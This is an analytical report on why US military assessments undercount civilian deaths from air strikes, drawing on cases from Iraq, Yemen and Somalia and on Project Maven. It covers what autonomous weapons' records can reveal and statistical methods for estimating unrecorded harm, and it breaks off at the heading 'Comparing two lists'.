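Pentagon files show that some civilian deaths the military initially missed were visible in its own video. The New York Times has released more than a thousand of the Pentagon's civilian harm assessments from the war against the Islamic State, and Airwars researchers have been reading and coding them. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, people watching a video feed saw a person dragging what they called "an unknown heavy object". After a report of civilian harm, reviewers played the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television and saw that the object was a child, whom the strike had killed.

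In May 2017, US forces attacked a vehicle because of its speed. Officials who watched the post-strike footage quickly identified the two dead as children. Watching for longer does not help much if viewers misread what they see. In Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016, observers watched a building for six hours and still mistook civilians for armed men in tactical vests. The strike killed at least seven civilians.

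The US military also undercounted the civilians killed by an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018. It had accepted that the strike killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups supplied new information, investigators examined the old footage with new methods and carried out more interviews. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* says they concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The military could make this correction because it had kept the video as well as its own conclusions about it.

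In other cases the camera never had a clear view. Before the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten members of one family, trees and a roof over part of the courtyard hid much of the scene. The size of a second blast after the strike seemed to confirm that the targeted car had carried a bomb, but officials later judged that a propane or gas tank had more likely caused it.

These assessments cannot provide a miss rate, because most exist only where somebody noticed or reported harm. The files are also incomplete if people work around the system. The New York Times reported that the American military had concealed a 2019 bombing in Syria that killed dozens of civilians. A secret American unit called Talon Anvil had ordered the strike, and people who worked with the unit said it often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians.

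The rejected cases are also hard to interpret. Myers (2022) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that it could call a report "not credible" if US forces had carried out no operation at that place and time, or if it judged the dead to be enemy fighters. In the first case, the death might still be real, perhaps from a strike whose position was wrong in the database. In the second, the military accepts that people died but disagrees about who they were. A table that lists both as "not credible" does not show which reason applied.

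### How seldom investigators went to look

The Columbia and CIVIC study covered 228 investigations. Investigators interviewed civilians in about one in five of them and visited the site in 16%, or about 36. According to The Intercept, the researchers believed that the lack of civilian testimony severely compromised the investigations.

These percentages describe how investigators worked, not how many deaths each investigation missed. The sample covers 2002 to 2015, so it excludes the battle of Mosul and the heaviest period of the air war against the Islamic State. The low rate of visits is still worrying given the Afghan finding, because the first look from the air seems to miss most of the harm, and visits would have found it.

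The March 2017 strike on Mosul's al-Jadidah neighbourhood shows what a site visit can add. An American aircraft dropped one guided bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building. Iraqi and US forces had watched the building closely but said they did not know that civilians were sheltering inside. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had stored there, according to the US military, and the building collapsed. Investigators inspected the site twice, found the bodies on the lower floors and identified the dead by talking to relatives. The American general who presented the findings put the civilian death toll at between 137 and 140.

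Until someone entered the ruins, the military's own evidence was consistent with an accurate strike on two fighters. A video of the collapse could have raised suspicion, but it could not have shown how many people were underneath.

Lewis told PBS that systemic issues played a part in such cases. He said that the military had processes in place, but that they contained flaws and unspoken assumptions, and that the same patterns kept recurring. Some Pentagon officials have treated the cases as isolated accidents, but the evidence favours Lewis, because unrelated accidents would not explain why assessments from the air so often missed deaths or why investigators went to so few sites.

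### The count for Yemen in 2025

The US bombed the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, for seven weeks in the spring of 2025. In its latest annual report to Congress, in August 2026, the Department of War said that three of those strikes had more likely than not harmed civilians, killing 153 and injuring 243. Airwars counts at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. It had referred all three of the strikes the department acknowledged to the military.

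The Pentagon has therefore accepted about two-thirds of the deaths that Airwars counts but only a tenth of the incidents. The shares differ because two of the three strikes, at the port of Ras Isa and at a migrant detention centre near Saada, killed 148 people in total. When both count deaths from the same strike, their figures mostly agree. Airwars found at least 84 deaths at Ras Isa, and the Pentagon found 80. For a strike on a house in Sanaa, Airwars initially found three or four deaths, and the Pentagon found five.

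So most of the gap comes from smaller incidents. If the two counts are also close for Saada, the other 27 or so incidents killed fewer than three people each on average. Large strikes on well-known places produce television pictures, hospital lists and official statements, while a strike that kills two people in a village may produce one social media post. A count of deaths can therefore look fairly complete even if it omits most fatal strikes. Engineers trying to learn how their weapons fail would need to know about those strikes too.

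The military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen as of 1 February 2026, nearly nine months after the campaign ended. Those reports also came through outside organisations. Even if all 15 are on Airwars' list, about 12 others on it have no published decision.

Outsiders had thus reported every Yemen incident that the Pentagon has accepted or said it is assessing. The military's own records may still have contained signs of harm, since a command may already have had doubts when a report arrived. At Ras Isa, the Houthis broadcast pictures of the bodies, which were reason enough to suspect deaths without drone video. The American command said at the time that the strike "was not intended to harm the people of ...", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). The figure of 80 dead became public 16 months later.

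The assessors visited none of the three sites and interviewed no witnesses, because the area was contested. They relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports, which the Pentagon says gave them a significant amount of reliable information. The two counts are close, which supports that claim for the accepted strikes. This is much weaker evidence about small strikes, for which there may have been few public reports.

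Even the final text contains an error. Its table gives 68 killed and 47 injured at Saada, but the paragraph below it reverses the numbers. The total of 153 matches the table, but *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians last year* (Turan, 2026) repeats the figure of 47 deaths. *Pentagon Review Confirms 153 Civilian Deaths From US Campaign Against Yemen Houthis* (Outlook India) reports that a second monitor, the Yemen Data Project, counts at least 238 dead and 467 injured. The two monitors' totals are fairly close, although the monitors may have used many of the same local sources.

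Monitors can miss deaths too. The campaign involved more than 1,000 strikes, so 30 harmful incidents would mean about 3% killed civilians, compared with 20% in Khan and Gopal's sample from Iraq. The strikes in Yemen may have been more careful or farther from homes. Some deaths may also have gone unreported in the press and on social media.

### The military's reply, and what a site visit can settle

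The Department of War says that monitors and news organisations use different methods from its own, and that their information can be incomplete or inaccurate on its own. The Department has planning data and intelligence that they lack. It also excludes from its counts people who lost their protection as civilians by taking part in hostilities. A monitor who has only a hospital photograph of a man in ordinary clothes might count him as a civilian when intercepted calls show that he was a fighter.

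The reply is partly persuasive. In the Sanaa strike, the military used its own information to reach a higher death toll than Airwars had first published, so its extra sources can evidently reveal victims as well as rule them out. But the argument about fighters has limits, because intelligence about a target does not make the other people killed combatants. Airwars reports that the target of the same strike was apparently the home of a sheikh who may have belonged to the Houthis, and that the dead included at least three of his children.

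Intelligence is also a poor check if it caused the mistake. In Kabul, American officials mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State militant. An assessor who used that identification to decide whether the dead man was a civilian would have repeated the error. A weapon's log has the same shared-cause problem when it relies on the image model that misidentified the target.

A site visit is the best way to establish that people died, how old they were and what the building was used for, so it can settle much of the dispute over children, hospitals and homes. It is less useful for deciding whether an adult had been fighting, although troops in Afghanistan sometimes tested the dead for traces of explosives.

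Witnesses can also mislead investigators. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* says that local people appear to have inflated the death tolls from strikes at Azizabad in 2008 and Farah in 2009 to claim more money. Families bury their dead quickly and local custom forbids exhuming them, so a team that arrives late may be unable to check the count. Some disagreement remained even after the visits to al-Jadidah. Airwars reports that the US finally accepted 105 deaths, well below the general's figure.

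Some disputes are purely about the legal status of the dead, which no camera or site visit could settle. In September 2025, the US began attacking boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports about 120 deaths in the attacks that year, but the Pentagon's annual report lists no civilian casualties in the region. Everyone agrees that people died, but Human Rights Watch (2026) calls the killings extrajudicial, while the administration treats the targets as terrorists.

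Disagreement over whether the dead were civilians or fighters probably explains some of the gap between the Pentagon's count and Airwars' count in Yemen. But the military has not said that the dead in the remaining incidents were fighters, and it is still examining many of the reports. Most of the gap currently comes from cases it has not decided.

### What would change with autonomous weapons

Roofs and rubble would hide people from an autonomous weapon's camera as they do from a pilot's. Families would still be afraid to come forward, and governments would still argue over who counts as a civilian. A database that records a blank casualty field as zero would be as misleading as it is now, and perhaps more so if software completed the form within seconds of the strike.

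Software that examines every frame at full resolution could reduce mistakes by tired or hurried viewers. It might have revealed the child in Ramadi without a 62-inch television. This would still require saved images and reviewing software that does not miss the same things as the weapon. Automatic copies of each launch record could make it harder for a unit such as Talon Anvil to hide a strike, if someone outside the unit controlled the copies. A small drone could inspect a site without exposing soldiers to an ambush, though it could not inspect the inside of a collapsed building.

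Autonomous weapons would probably worsen other causes of missed harm. In Iraq and Syria, some reports of civilian harm came from the coalition's own aircrews and ground units. A munition that attacks alone has no crew to report seeing a child. Lewis warned in 2013, citing Libya and Pakistan, that air strikes without a supporting ground force needed special care. Many autonomous strikes would also take place without one.

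The loss of ground checks could have a large effect. Suppose that imagery alone reveals 10% of harmful strikes, and a ground check reveals 90%. If troops check 30% of the harmful strikes and the force relies on imagery for the rest, it will detect

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

or 34% of them. If troops can check only 2%, the share falls to about 12%. The miss rate rises from 66% to 88%, although neither the cameras nor the inspectors have become any worse.

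Misidentification would make this more serious. According to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, it was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and troops often discovered it only when they examined the site. An autonomous weapon's log would contain the same mistake, as with the farm truck. Local knowledge can matter as much as a better image. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that Red Cross officials had routinely visited the detention centre near Saada before the US bombed it. An image of the roof would not have shown those visits.

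Second explosions could become a more common source of missed harm if armies send drones to find fuel. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone was trained to recognise propane tanks, which can burn or explode after the weapon's camera is destroyed. If another drone filmed a large blast, its software might log it as proof of a military target, as people in Kabul did at first.

The number of strikes may be the hardest problem. US forces used more than 10,000 munitions in Iran in 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. In the much smaller Yemen campaign, 15 incidents were still undecided nine months later, even though people had chosen the targets and Airwars had supplied many of the dates and places.

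## Which gaps can be filled only with data the weapon did not keep?

If two different events would have produced the same record, no analysis of that record can tell them apart. That is why someone had to go inside the collapsed building in Mosul, where reviewing video would not have revealed what was underneath. In Ramadi, investigators found the child by looking again at footage they already had.

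### Two strikes, one record

Suppose two munitions each strike a storehouse at night. The storehouses look identical from above, but one is empty and a family of five is asleep in the other. Both cameras film a grey metal roof getting larger, and both munitions transmit "depot 0.88, impact, success".

An analyst can apply any software to these two records, but because the input is the same, the answer will be too. If the answer is "nobody inside", it is right about the empty storehouse and wrong about the other by five people. The formula that assessors could use to weigh a log makes the same point:

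odds after = odds before × P(record | occupied) / P(record | empty)

When both events produce the same record, the fraction equals 1. If people sleep in 30% of the storehouses in that district, the chance that this one was occupied is still 30% after the analyst reads the file.

No two real videos match pixel for pixel, but the differences help only if they depend on whether someone is inside. Suppose a car stands outside 60% of occupied storehouses and 20% of empty ones. The chance that the storehouse was occupied then rises to about 56% if the saved video shows a car and falls to about 18% if it doesn't. The one-line summary doesn't mention a car in either case, so for an analyst who has only that line, the chance stays at 30%.

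An analyst can therefore learn more from saved images than from a summary line. But even perfect images of a closed roof cannot show whether a family is underneath. A neighbour who knows who slept there could tell the analyst.

### Where the missing data might be

Corrections fall into four groups, depending on whether the data they need are in the stored record, held elsewhere in the military, available on the ground or from third parties, or gone. The table lists the groups in that order.

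| Gap | Correction | Data needed | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farm truck logged as military | Run a better classifier, then have a person check | Raw images | The army, if the images survived |
| A low score that a threshold removed | Replay the original software | Raw images, software version and settings | The army and the manufacturer |
| A position that drifted | Match landmarks to a map | Raw images of the terrain | The army |
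| A munition that sent no record | Compare launches with records received | Munition counts and mission orders | The launching unit |
| A "success" that hit a wall | Watch the explosion and its aftermath | A second aircraft's video | The unit that flew it |
| People under a roof | Find out who was inside | Site visit, witnesses, burial records | Families, rescuers, local officials |
| A death days later | Trace the wounded | Hospital records | Hospitals |
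| Damage to nearby buildings | Compare images from before and after | Satellite images | Companies and governments |
| A bystander visible only in deleted video, whom no witness knew | None | The deleted video | Nobody |

### Corrections from the stored record

Saved images allow the widest range of corrections. Engineers can run a newer detector on them or rerun the weapon's original software. The same program normally gives the same output for the same input, so a rerun can recover the score of 0.62 that the hypothetical munition discarded two seconds before it hit the farm truck.

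A newer detector will also raise false alarms. Suppose an army has video from 1,000 strikes, 50 of which show a bystander. If the detector finds 90% of the bystanders and wrongly flags 5% of the other videos, it will flag 45 videos correctly and about 48 wrongly. A person can check those 93 videos much faster than all 1,000, but five bystanders will still go unnoticed.

Images can also reveal some clock errors. The sun appears to move 15 degrees an hour, so if someone set the clock to the wrong time zone, the direction of the shadows will clearly not match the recorded time. In one minute the sun moves only a quarter of a degree, which is too little to measure in most footage. To detect a one-minute error, an analyst would need a second clock, such as the time signal from navigation satellites, which jamming may have blocked.

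If the weapon kept only derived entries, analysts can do little more than catch contradictions, such as a recorded flight time longer than the battery could last.

### What other military records can add

Counting munitions is an easy way to find missing engagements. If a unit launched 40 munitions and received 31 records, it has nine attacks or crashes to look for, and the mission orders show roughly where. If a site visit shows that a weapon misclassified a bus as a truck, engineers can use records of software versions to recheck every strike made with the same version, including those that drew no complaint.

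Stock lists can also help to establish who attacked. On 10 November 2026, a strike in northern Somalia killed two men who, a relative said, were collecting frankincense. Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026) relays an investigation by The Guardian in which weapons analysts studied photographs of the shrapnel. They judged that one piece, a tail fin, probably came from a Chinese-made guided bomb, either a GB-25 or a GB-50. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly bought GB-50s, but it did not answer the newspaper's questions. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, said it "did not conduct a strike" that day. The fin makes an Emirati strike more likely but does not prove it, because drones that carry these bombs are increasingly common in Africa.

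Debris from a strike at Baxaya on 21 May, which killed a pregnant woman and her three children, leaves even more doubt about who was responsible. According to Axadle's *Investigation Identifies Turkish-Made Missiles in Deadly Somalia Airstrike*, the fragments matched a Turkish missile that the Bayraktar TB2 drone fires. Somalia, Turkey and the Emirates all fly that drone, and a strike by any of them would have left the same fragments. Inventory records showing which air force had two fewer missiles that evening might identify the attacker, but each government controls its own records.

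Neither account describes these weapons as autonomous. Even the government that launched an autonomous munition might know only that it had launched it and received no further information.

### What witnesses, hospitals and graves can show

On 15 November 2025, a series of explosions hit Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia. elDiarioAR's *Asesinados al volver del colegio*, a Spanish version of another Guardian investigation, concludes that an American air attack killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. The reporters reconstructed the attack from photographs, video, witness accounts and X-rays of children's shrapnel wounds.

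AFRICOM confirmed strikes in the area on 14 and 15 November but said the information on 10 to 12 reported deaths did not meet its more-likely-than-not standard of proof. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the command did not specify whether it had interviewed relatives, hospital staff or other witnesses. The strike dates AFRICOM confirmed make the Guardian's account hard to dismiss, though ground fighting in the area leaves some doubt about individual deaths.

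Witnesses can name the people who were inside a house, which a camera above the roof cannot do. One grandfather in Jamaame named four dead grandsons, aged four to ten, and their mother, but he could not be expected to know which country's aircraft he had heard.

An X-ray shows that metal entered a child's body, but usually not who made or fired it. The fragment itself might reveal more, but doctors have warned that removing the one near a Jamaame boy's thigh could paralyse him. Hospital registers add names, dates and later deaths, but they often omit people who died at the scene and never reached a hospital.

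Burial records can fill that gap if someone keeps them. They may not give a cause of death, though, and a family that buries its dead at home may leave no record. Burial records also cannot show whether a dead adult was a fighter.

Counts by aid organisations need care too. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths around Jamaame between 16 and 18 November. The Guardian's minimum is also 12, but the network's dates are later and its count includes deaths from ground fighting. The network may have recorded the same people when the news reached it, or 12 others. Comparing names could show which, but investigators would first have to find the families, and the network reported that 22,800 people left Jamaame and nearby villages in three days.

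### What satellites can show

An army, a journalist or a human rights group can buy satellite images of places they cannot visit. Damage-mapping software compares these images with a map or older images and marks the buildings that appear damaged.

The *HASTE* (2026) paper describes one such system, which researchers used after earthquakes hit the Venezuelan coast in June 2026. Five satellite scenes covered about 210 square kilometres and 72,000 buildings. The researchers marked the 3,000 buildings hidden by cloud as "unknown", whereas the casualty forms in Afghanistan would have shown zero. The software flagged 8,400 of the rest, or 12%, as damaged. It does not count rubble that falls outside a building's outline, so the map tends to miss some damaged buildings.

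The 12% is the share of buildings flagged, which is different from the software's accuracy. To measure accuracy, people must inspect a sample of both flagged and unflagged buildings. Even a good result after an earthquake may not carry over to war, because isolated strikes damage far fewer buildings. Consider software that finds 80% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 3% of intact ones:

| | Earthquake | Isolated strikes |
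|---|---|---|
| Buildings in view | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Actually damaged | 8,280 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 6,624 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,822 | 2,069 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 78% | 2% |

In this invented comparison, the software works equally well in both places, but an analyst searching for unrecorded strikes would have to check about 50 flagged buildings to find one that a strike had damaged. If a villager reported the place and date, the analyst could check a single building instead.

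Radar satellites can make images at night and through cloud, but they have trouble with small damage. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a review of the methods, distortions in radar images can hide fine detail and blur the edges of objects. Radar alone is therefore less accurate for outlining buildings and grading their damage. These distortions could hide the hole that a small warhead makes in a roof.

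All these methods can find damaged buildings but can't find people. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) supplies 922 pairs of satellite images for training software to recognise the effects of war. Its six labels cover damaged buildings, farmland and greenhouses, as well as new buildings, camps and greenhouses. The "new camp" label is the closest to a record of people, since a camp can show where families have fled. Each pixel covers 3.2 by 3.2 metres, and a person lying on the ground would fill less than a tenth of that area. Some commercial satellites take much sharper pictures, but none can photograph people through a roof, and images taken after the two storehouse strikes would show similar holes.

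### Corrections that are no longer possible

Evidence disappears at different speeds. A recorder may overwrite video within minutes, witnesses may leave within days, and people soon fill in craters, as the Army's engineer found in Saudi Arabia.

Rescuers often have to clear rubble to find the dead, but doing so moves bodies and fragments whose positions could show which explosion caused the deaths. Photographing each piece before moving it would preserve some of that evidence, though people looking for survivors can hardly be expected to stop to do this.

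Satellite archives can last for years, but they help only if a satellite photographed the site between the strike and the clearance. An analyst cannot order an image of a past date, so an army that waits to see whether a case becomes important may lose any chance to correct its record.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Data can also exist but be inaccessible. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme whose software marks possible targets in drone video and other images. People decide whether to strike, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon, but it raises the same question of whether software contributed to a civilian's death.

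*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, examines American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The figures below come from a blog's summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from the other rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
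|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The remaining deaths, about 19, may be due to a change in how the strikes were chosen or carried out, or to chance. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to perhaps 32 in 153, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

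Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, because finding more targets was one of its aims, but the investigation names other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

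To separate these causes, a researcher would first compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules. The number of strikes that used it is classified. Suppose it was 75 of the 153, and that 32 strikes harmed civilians. If 24 of the harmful strikes used Maven, the rate of harm was 32% with the software and 10% without it. If eight did, the rate was 11% with it and 31% without it. The public totals would be the same in both cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven tripled the risk to civilians or cut it by about two-thirds.

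The Intercept's version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), states there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right, but the public figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir, which supplies the system, calls its technology critical to protecting civilians in war. Testing that claim would also require the withheld list of strikes.

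The totals are uncertain. Airwars draws on news media, military statements, replies to freedom of information requests and social media, according to *Appendix A* (2023), a data set from UCLA's law school. It lists 329 likely American air strikes against al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, notes that some of the alleged strikes rest on a single source and that some attributions to the United States are only inferences. Attribution became harder as more countries joined the fighting. Airwars added a category for unknown international forces in August 2024, according to its *US Forces in Somalia*.

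### Secret or never recorded?

The US military may not know which of its strikes used AI. In February 2024, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official said that Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had been standing metres from a parked car when a strike hit it.

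In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes an official had described. Both statements could be true. If nobody recorded when analysts used the software, an investigation would find no indication of it even if they had used it.

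Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says none examined the technology used in choosing the target. The data may exist elsewhere. The agency that runs Maven has created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If the label stayed attached until the strike, assessors could look it up.

Even a full list might come too late to measure the software's effect in newer wars. Foreign Policy In Focus, which publishes commentary on American policy, reported in July 2026 that Maven had supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, there are few strikes without Maven to compare them with, though investigators could still trace individual mistakes.

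### Who can get to the evidence

AFRICOM has kept records of alleged civilian harm that it did not publish. The Intercept (2019) learned through a freedom of information request that the command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) listed seven more reports from the first half of 2019, which alleged that at least 18 civilians were killed or wounded. In February 2020, the command still acknowledged no civilian casualties from 2019. According to UA.News, it has at times revised its findings on Somalia and accepted harm it had first denied. Researchers can start checking an unproven allegation if they know its date and place.

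The command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). It still publishes a count of its strikes and, as the Jamaame case shows, sometimes answers questions about a particular one. Villagers can use a strike count without casualty estimates to work out where to direct a complaint, but they learn little from it about whether anyone has looked into the harm.

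The attacker usually has the launch data, while the people on the other side of the front have the bodies, witnesses and wreckage. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators had the drone's computer but not its crew's mission orders. Each side needs the other's evidence to check its own conclusions, but neither has much reason to share it during a war.

Troops who do reach a site may have as little as five to ten minutes there before they must move, according to *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025). They spend that time on their mission and their own safety, so they can seldom search the site as police would.

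### Military records as evidence in court

The law of war does not specify what evidence investigators must collect, as Just Security notes, and states have wide discretion over what evidence is enough for criminal charges. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends using "all feasible means" to collect and preserve evidence. Nobody has settled whether that includes saving an autonomous weapon's raw images.

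A prosecutor who knows that a log exists may still be unable to get it. Wells explains that armed forces classify almost all the material they collect and can usually withhold it lawfully. A military that received the log from another country normally needs that country's permission to pass it on. A case involving allied drones might therefore need two governments to agree before a judge sees the log.

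The next difficulty is showing that the log is authentic. Soldiers may not have recorded where they found a memory chip, who handled it or whether anyone changed its contents. Judges can exclude a log with these gaps or give it no weight. An expert may also have to explain how the software produced the log's entries, and the only experts who know the software well may come from the manufacturer.

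Secrecy can make the trial unfair. A defendant has a right to examine the evidence and to receive anything the prosecution holds that might help the defence. If the prosecution shows one minute of video in which a person stands beside a truck, but the army withholds the software's settings, the defence cannot check whether the system warned the operator or hid the person from view.

Courts have overcome such problems before. At Nuremberg, the principal evidence against Nazi leaders came from hundreds of tons of official German documents that the Allies had seized. But the Allies could search German offices because they occupied the country, and a prosecutor investigating a drone strike during a war normally has no such access to the attacker's files. Wells expects drones and military AI to collect more potential evidence, but also to make armed forces less willing to share it and to make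 it harder for courts to use.

A judge also has to separate what happened from what the attackers knew. In the storehouse case, a log that records no people is no evidence that the building was empty, but it may be good evidence that the munition sent its operator no warning. That would not clear the commander, who may have known from other reports that families slept in the storehouses, or chosen the munition despite knowing that its software had no label for people. Evidence of what the commander knew and decided would be in mission orders, test results and messages written before the launch.

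## How can the number of unrecorded failures be estimated?

An army can estimate how many harmful strikes its weapons failed to record, but only with evidence from outside the record. The most reliable way is to visit the sites of a random sample of strikes that look harmless in the record. Where nobody can do that, analysts can compare two lists of known cases and use the overlap to estimate how many cases are on neither. Researchers have used both methods to count war deaths.

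Suppose an army's munitions have carried out 1,000 engagements, and the records show that 10 of them harmed civilians. Assume those 10 entries are correct. The other 990 engagements are unflagged, meaning their records contain no sign of harm.

### What the record alone can establish

The recorded rate of harm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This is a lower bound, because any harm among the unflagged strikes would add to it. If u is the share of unflagged strikes that harmed civilians, the true rate is

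0.01 + 0.99 × u

The record alone can't be used to estimate u, the share of strikes recorded as harmless that did harm civilians. If the record shows harm in 1% of strikes, the true rate could be anywhere from 1%, if u is zero, to an implausible 100%, if u is one. An army that reports a rate of 1% has assumed that u is zero.

Health authorities faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had test results for a small part of the population and little information about the rest. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) set credible lower and upper limits, L and U, on the unknown rate among untested people. Applied to the 1,000 engagements, this method gives a range for the true rate with a width of 0.99 × (U − L). Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged strikes, so studying the 10 flagged ones more closely would barely reduce it.

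*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) recalculated the upper limit on infections each time it tightened its assumptions about who got tested. An army could likewise publish an upper limit on harmful strikes for each set of assumptions. With no assumptions, up to 1,000 strikes may have been harmful. If the army can show that 400 of the unflagged munitions landed in uninhabited desert, the maximum falls to 600. If it also assumes that at most half of the remaining 590 unflagged munitions did harm, the maximum falls to 305. A reader who accepts the evidence about the desert but not the second assumption can use 600 as the maximum.

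### Visiting a random sample of sites

To narrow the range further, the army has to find out what happened at some of the unflagged sites. Suppose it numbers all 990, draws 100 at random and sends a team to each. The teams find that 12 of the 100 strikes harmed civilians. The estimated number of harmful strikes is

10 + 990 × 0.12 = 128.8

or about 129. The record caught 10 of those 129, which is about 8%, so its miss rate is about 92%.

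A different draw of 100 sites would probably have produced a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this kind of uncertainty, gives a range for the true share from the observed share p and the number of visits n:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% range, z is 1.96. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the share of unflagged strikes that did harm lies between 7.0% and 19.8%. The total number of harmful strikes is then between 79 and 206, and the record flagged 5% to 13% of them.

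A hundred visits can show that the record is badly incomplete, but not whether it missed 70 harmful strikes or nearly 200. Four times as many visits would roughly halve the range. If teams found harm at 48 of 400 sites, the total missed would lie between 101 and 164. If 100 visits found no harm, the total missed could still be as high as about 47, so that result would not prove the record complete.

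The calculation works only if the army chooses the sites at random. Suppose its teams visit 100 sites where villagers have complained and find harm at 60. Applying that 60% to all 990 sites would give a total of 604, which is far too high if villagers mostly complain when someone has been hurt. If the teams instead visit 100 sites near a main road that civilians had already left, they might find harm at three, and the total would be too low, at 40. Random selection avoids both errors because a site's chance of a visit doesn't depend on whether anyone complained or how easy it is to reach. If a team can't reach a site on its list and inspects a more convenient one instead, the sample is no longer random.

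Sites do not need an equal chance of being visited, as long as the army knows each site's chance. Suppose 200 of the unflagged strikes were in towns and 790 in open country. The army expects more harm in towns, so it makes 60 of its 100 visits there. The teams find harm at 24 of the 60 town sites (40%) and two of the 40 country sites (5%). The estimate for the unflagged strikes is 200 × 0.40 + 790 × 0.05, or about 120, almost the same as before. An analyst who ignored the unequal chances and applied the overall rate of 26% to all 990 sites would get 257.

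Site visits miss some harm too. If a team recognises only 80% of harmful strikes, perhaps because the families have left, and finds harm at 12% of sites, the true share is 15% and the total is about 159. Correcting for false reports from witnesses would lower the estimate.

Inaccessible sites are a bigger problem for the estimate. Suppose 300 of the 990 sites lie behind enemy lines, and the army drew its 100 visits from the other 690. The 12% then applies only to those 690, which gives about 83 harmful strikes. Adding the 10 flagged ones makes 93, plus any harmful strikes at the 300 inaccessible sites. If the rate there was also 12%, the total is 129 again. If it was twice as high, the total is 165. If all 300 strikes caused harm, the total is 393, and the visits alone can't rule that out.

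### A random sample in Gaza

Random sampling is possible during a war, at least where people can move around. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, used it to check the Gaza Ministry of Health's count of violent deaths. Interviewers visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025 and asked who had lived in each on the day before the war and what had happened to each person. The survey covered 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently.

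From this, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had recorded about 49,090, or 65% of the central estimate. The researchers counted people rather than strikes and did not try to establish which weapon killed them, so the results provide no evidence about autonomous weapons. But the survey did measure how much an official list had missed, as the 100 site visits would.

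The interviewers could not enter Northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where about a fifth of the population remained, so they interviewed people displaced from those areas. The researchers calculated that higher mortality among those who stayed behind could raise the estimate by 7% to 27%. The interviewers also could not reach households in which everyone had died. A team inspecting strike sites would likewise have no one to interview at a farmhouse with no survivors, but it could see the ruins and ask the neighbours.

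Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin have challenged the survey in a letter to the journal that published it. The letter's title, given in BFHU's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, indicates that it concerns how well the sample represented the population and how much results differed between interviewers. Ynetnews' *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* adds the concern that relatives in different households may have reported the same death.

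The point about interviewers has some merit. One of the ten teams recorded 100 of the 393 deaths. Spagat and colleagues attribute this to where the team worked, including heavily attacked areas and shelters that gave priority to families with casualties. Without that team's data, the estimate drops substantially, to 64,100, but is still well above the ministry's figure. To limit double counting, interviewers asked only about people who had lived together before the war. The households they recorded were slightly smaller than the population average, whereas one would expect them to be larger if people had added relatives from elsewhere.

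### Comparing two lists

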